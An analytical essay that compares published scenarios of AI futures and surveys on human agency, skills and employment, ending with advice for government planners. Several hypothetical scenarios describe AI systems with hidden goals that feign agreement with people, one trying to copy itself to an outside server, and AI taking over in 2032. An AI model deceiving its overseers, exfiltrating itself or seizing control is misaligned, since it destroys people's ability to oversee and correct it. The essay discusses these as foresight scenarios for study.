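Tegmark asked what might follow if people built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, or if something prevented them. In *Reversion*, people go back to a simple life like that of the Amish. In *1984*, a surveillance state bans the research. In *Gatekeeper*, an AI's only aim is to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, and it otherwise interferes as little as it can.

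In several other outcomes AI is in charge, and how well people live has little to do with how much power they have. In *Benevolent dictator*, an AI enforces strict rules, but people live well and most of them approve. In *Zookeeper*, an AI keeps some people alive, and they hate their situation. In *Protector god*, a hidden AI steers events for people's benefit while they believe they are in control.

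*Egalitarian utopia* comes closest to describing a good life in which people's work isn't needed. Nobody owns property, robots make what people want, and everyone has a guaranteed income. But somebody might still build a superintelligence, so this society would probably need something like the gatekeeper to prevent that and last.

The Foresight Institute picked two hopeful futures. In its Tool AI pathway, people develop AI that does particular jobs under their direction, and avoid agents that pursue goals by themselves. The other pathway, d/acc (defensive or decentralised acceleration), comes from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power, such as better vaccines and more secure software.

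An agent that finishes a job will often sell better than a Tool AI system that waits for instructions, so companies would need some reason not to build agents. People can also miss out on learning skills when they direct the tool themselves, as pupils did when they had chatbots do their homework. The Tool AI pathway is therefore better at keeping people in charge of decisions than at preserving their skills.

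### The same AI with different results

Two of the British narratives, *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, assume the same level of AI. It matches the average person at most mental tasks by about 2030, writes all software and completes projects that would take an experienced person a month or more.

In *Augmented Growth*, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mostly use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff, unemployment stays stable, and wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In *Transformation Economy*, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and an AI worker costs far less than a person. Firms let AI agents run entire projects, unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the people replaced find other work. People still approve the most important decisions, but they overrule AI less and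 less.

The contrast between the two scenarios illustrates that capability alone may not determine people's place, but it isn't evidence for this, because the writers built the contrast in. The Government Office for Science also warns that the laws and customs that protect workers in *Augmented Growth* might not last long after 2030, so this scenario could be an early stage of the other.

Even while *Augmented Growth* lasts, many workers' mental skills waste away, and many depend entirely on AI to do their jobs and struggle when it fails. These workers have a say, a job and a pay rise, so AI has enhanced what they can do as well as making them dependent on it.

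AI progress slows after 2028 in the two more cautious narratives, *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*. In *Slow Burn*, people keep AI under tight control and lose mainly junior jobs. In *Open Frontier*, anyone can modify cheap models, there are more layoffs, and rogue AI systems occasionally cause outages. In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms experts at virtually everything from 2029, and people almost always approve its recommendations even though they struggle to understand them. The leading system has hidden goals, and each approval gives it more freedom to pursue them.

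### Where the storylines split

CFG's storylines all begin in mid-2025, and each has a point after which its two endings differ.

| Storyline | When the endings split | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Mid-2027 | Whether one company's largest training run produces a much better agent |
| Big AI | Early 2027 | Whether Europe has a competitive alternative to American AI |
| Diplomacy | Early 2029 | Whether researchers learn to tell when AI is deceiving them |
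| Arms race | Mid-2028 | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it |
| Take-off | Early 2030 | Whether AI systems really shared people's goals |

Where these scenarios split, people's place changes because of a technical result or an international crisis, rather than a decision about jobs, schools or who should have the final say. Voters and employers still make choices that matter.

In the Take-off storyline, AI systems run whole organisations by 2030, and the people at the top mostly approve what AI recommends because they have learned that it is nearly always right. In one ending, which goes fairly well, most countries pay everyone a basic income, the remaining jobs involve physical work or personal contact, and AI consults people regularly but no longer acts solely in their interest. In the other ending, AI systems that had only pretended to share people's goals take over in 2032.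 They leave people comfortable enclaves covering an area the size of North America, and by 2196 only 220 million people are left.

The two histories are identical until 2030, so nobody watching events before then could tell which one they were in. By that point the systems' goals have already formed, and people have lost the habit of overruling them. The last good chance to change the outcome came years earlier.

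### Who decides, who keeps their skills, who is needed

The table applies the three questions about agency, skill and economic role to every scenario. The entries are judgements, because few scenarios address all three directly. "Unclear" means the scenario has too little detail to judge.

| Source | Scenario | Who decides? | Do people keep their skills? | Is their work needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
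| Tegmark | Libertarian utopia | Mostly AI, outside human-only zones | If they choose | No |
| | Benevolent dictator | AI | If they choose | No |
| | Egalitarian utopia | People | If they choose | No |
| | Gatekeeper | People, except on superintelligence | Unclear | Unclear |
| | Protector god | A hidden AI | Probably | Probably |
| | Enslaved god | Whoever controls the AI | Unclear | No |
| | 1984 | A surveillance state | Probably | Probably |
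| | Reversion | People | Yes, the old ones | Yes |
| | Zookeeper | AI | Probably not | No |
| | Conquerors, Descendants, Self-destruction | No people left | No people left | No people left |
| Government Office for Science | Slow Burn | People | Mostly | Yes |
| | Open Frontier | People, apart from rogue AI | Mostly | Yes, in most sectors |
| | Augmented Growth | People | Many do not | Yes |
| | Transformation Economy | AI more and more | Fewer people learn them | Much less |
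| | Take-Off | AI, with people signing | Many do not | Mostly physical and personal work |
| CFG | A bright winter | People | Mostly | Yes |
| | Decentralised mayhem | People, under constant cyberattack | Unclear | Probably |
| | The agent economy | People directing agents | New skills replace old | For those who adapt |
| | Silicon blackmail | Five American companies | Unclear | Less |
| | Licensed utopia | Governments and licensed companies | Some fade | Less |
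| | Unstable pause | American and Chinese governments | Unclear | Unclear |
| | Hot war | Largely automated military commands | Unclear | Unclear |
| | Multipolar world | Three rival blocs | Unclear | Probably |
| | The cognitive revolution | AI that consults people | Social and creative ones | Little |
| | Loss of control | AI | Probably not | No |
| Foresight Institute | Tool AI | People | Probably | Yes |
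| | d/acc | Many separate groups | Probably | Yes |

In scenarios where people in general make the decisions, others mostly still need their work, but in scenarios where AI decides, others mostly don't. This pattern fits the gradual disempowerment hypothesis but does not support it, because in most of the scenarios the writers chose to have more capable AI both take control from people and make their work unnecessary.

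*Egalitarian utopia* is the only future in which people in general clearly make the decisions even though nobody needs their work. None of the studies that give dates describes a country reaching it. CFG's *Licensed utopia* comes closest. In it, an international treaty lets a few companies build advanced AI if they accept inspections and pay a 25% tax, which the member countries share. Economic growth reaches 7% a year, and governments give up on retraining and redistribute wealth on a large scale. Families have more leisure, but many people worry about the power of the licensed companies.

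Skills have the most "unclear" entries, and no scenario includes a government that pays people to keep practicing work that AI does better. That omission is partly deliberate, since the British narratives leave out any action by the British government. But in CFG's Diplomacy storyline, millions of people choose to limit their use of AI and support businesses that guarantee human-only service. This might unintentionally preserve some skills, though probably not the ability to restart a power grid.

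The studies also contain little about people who take orders from AI. This could happen in *Take-Off*, where AI runs projects and the remaining jobs need human hands or company. A care worker there might be indispensable, which would help protect her income, but still have no say in how she works.

### Asking experts instead

For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology developers, business leaders, researchers and activists whether AI systems in 2035 would be designed to let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Of those asked, 56% said no and 44% said yes. The report was published three months after ChatGPT's release.

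The 56% is the share of replies, not the probability that people lose control. Pew calls the exercise nonscientific because the respondents were not a random sample of experts, and it isn't clear what a random sample of experts on the future would be. If people worried about AI were one and a half times as likely to reply as people who weren't, 56% of the replies would correspond to only about 46% of everyone invited.

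Even a perfect sample would not show how confident people were, because the question recorded only yes or no answers. If all 540 respondents had put the chance of losing control at 55%, all would have answered no, and the result would have been 100% no. Pew also describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that people will stay in control, so that figure does not separate hope from expectation.

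The question's wording is ambiguous too. In a 2023 blog post also titled *The Future of Human Agency*, one respondent noted that the question could be about whether such technology is possible, whether some of it will exist or whether most technology will be like that. The respondent expected it to exist but doubted that people would use it. Someone with that view could reasonably have given either answer.

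Elon University ran a similar exercise in early 2025. For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), nearly 300 experts answered three multiple-choice questions and nearly 200 wrote essays. According to Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025), a majority expected "deep and meaningful" or greater change in people's native capacities and behaviours within ten years. Experts who expected a large change may still have disagreed about whether it would be good. The center says this sample was not random either.

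The essays are more useful than the percentages because they contain reasons. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part I*, the research scientist Eric Saund predicts that people who make the effort to learn how AI works will keep their mastery, while most will become passive recipients of what it offers. He argues that market forces will make AI helpful and then indispensable, and that everyday mental skills will survive as hobbies, as chess has. The consultant Rabia Yasmeen is more optimistic, imagining assistants that handle 75% of life's administration and save people six hours of digital chores a day. Those figures imply that people now spend about eight hours a day on such chores, which seems far too high.

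A survey of the public avoids some of these problems. In July 2025 the Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 1,005 Americans, according to The Center Square's *Impact by AI on 12 core human capacities worsens by 2035*. *Public views on being human in 2035* (2025) reports that 52% expected AI's effect on human capacities by 2035 to be revolutionary or "deep and meaningful". Another 38% expected clear and distinct changes, 7% barely perceptible ones and 3% none that mattered. Americans expected more harm than good for each of the 12 capacities in the survey, including people's sense of agency, according to the center's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026). Such a survey can show what the public believes, but most of the public has no special knowledge of what AI will do by 2035.

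A later canvass by the same centre received replies from 386 experts. It seems to be the basis for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), which reports that experts want radical change across institutions and expect AI to be significantly more influential within ten years or less. Like the earlier canvasses, this one reflects the worries of people who chose to reply.

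### Dates, governments and good stories

Scenarios that give dates go out of date quickly. CFG finished its research in April 2025, and in its Plateau storyline AI progress has levelled off by late 2026. METR's measurements from November 2026 show progress continuing, at least for the kinds of work it tests. Progress could still stall later, as it does in *Slow Burn*.

The British narratives may also underestimate the pace of AI progress. In the two that assume current trends continue, AI completes month-long projects by 2030. If the task length METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a working week to a month by summer 2027. The Government Office for Science points out that METR's figures cover structured, easily checked work, and much office work is messier. Even so, a department that takes 2030 as the earliest date for such systems could be caught unprepared.

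The larger problem is that these studies stop before the long run. The British report adds a short outlook to 2040, in which robots increasingly look able to automate physical work on a large scale. It suggests that this may require a new social contract, since people now exchange their labour for what they need, but it doesn't describe one. Tegmark looks much further ahead but skips the decades in between, when a country would have to decide how to tax machines and what to teach children.

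Assumptions about government matter as much. Leaving out British policy is sensible for testing, because officials can add a proposal to a scenario and see what it changes. But it makes *Transformation Economy* a poor prediction, because governments seldom do nothing when unemployment reaches recession levels. In CFG's scenarios, governments do respond, mostly through bodies that exist today, such as NATO and the United Nations' nuclear agency. CFG says little about whether those bodies would still answer to voters who had lost their jobs.

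A well-told story can also seem likelier than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The combined event could not be more likely than the break alone, yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for the combined event and 0.14% for the break alone.

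Published scenarios often include events that make their outcomes easier to believe. In *Take-Off*, a leaked memo suggests that an AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server, which makes its hidden goals more believable. Readers who find the story convincing should ask how likely its ending would seem without the memo.

### Planning without probabilities

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, but some decisions don't require them. For example, a health service might consider making junior doctors diagnose some patients without AI, with a senior doctor checking. In *Open Frontier*, these doctors could keep working when rogue systems cause outages. In *Augmented Growth*, the rule would slow the loss of skills, and in *Transformation Economy*, it would protect training places that employers are cutting. In *Take-Off*, a few more people might notice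 a bad recommendation. In *Slow Burn*, the rule would waste a little money. Since it would be worth having in the other four scenarios, the service can adopt it without knowing which future is coming.

Retraining office workers for other office jobs is harder to judge. It could work in *Slow Burn*, but in CFG's Take-off storyline governments launch such programmes and then find that AI could do many of the new jobs within a year. A planner therefore needs some idea of how likely each future is, and scenarios can at least help identify which probabilities matter. If a reserve of trained staff costs £1 billion and would save £20 billion in a future with widespread AI failures, it is worth paying for when the chance of that future is above 5%. Judging whether the chance is above 5% is much easier than estimating it exactly.

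Departments can also adapt the narratives to their own work. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care used the three with the most capable AI, extended them further into the future and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. It took AI's capability as given and asked how well the health system would use it. A schools ministry could do the same and also ask what children should be able to do without AI, a question these studies mostly neglect.

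Scenarios can also help officials choose what to measure. How often people overrule AI, or catch mistakes planted to test them, would be a better guide than demand for junior programmers or tests of what AI can do. Demand for junior programmers falls in most of these futures, and AI is equally capable in *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, so testing its abilities would not distinguish the two.
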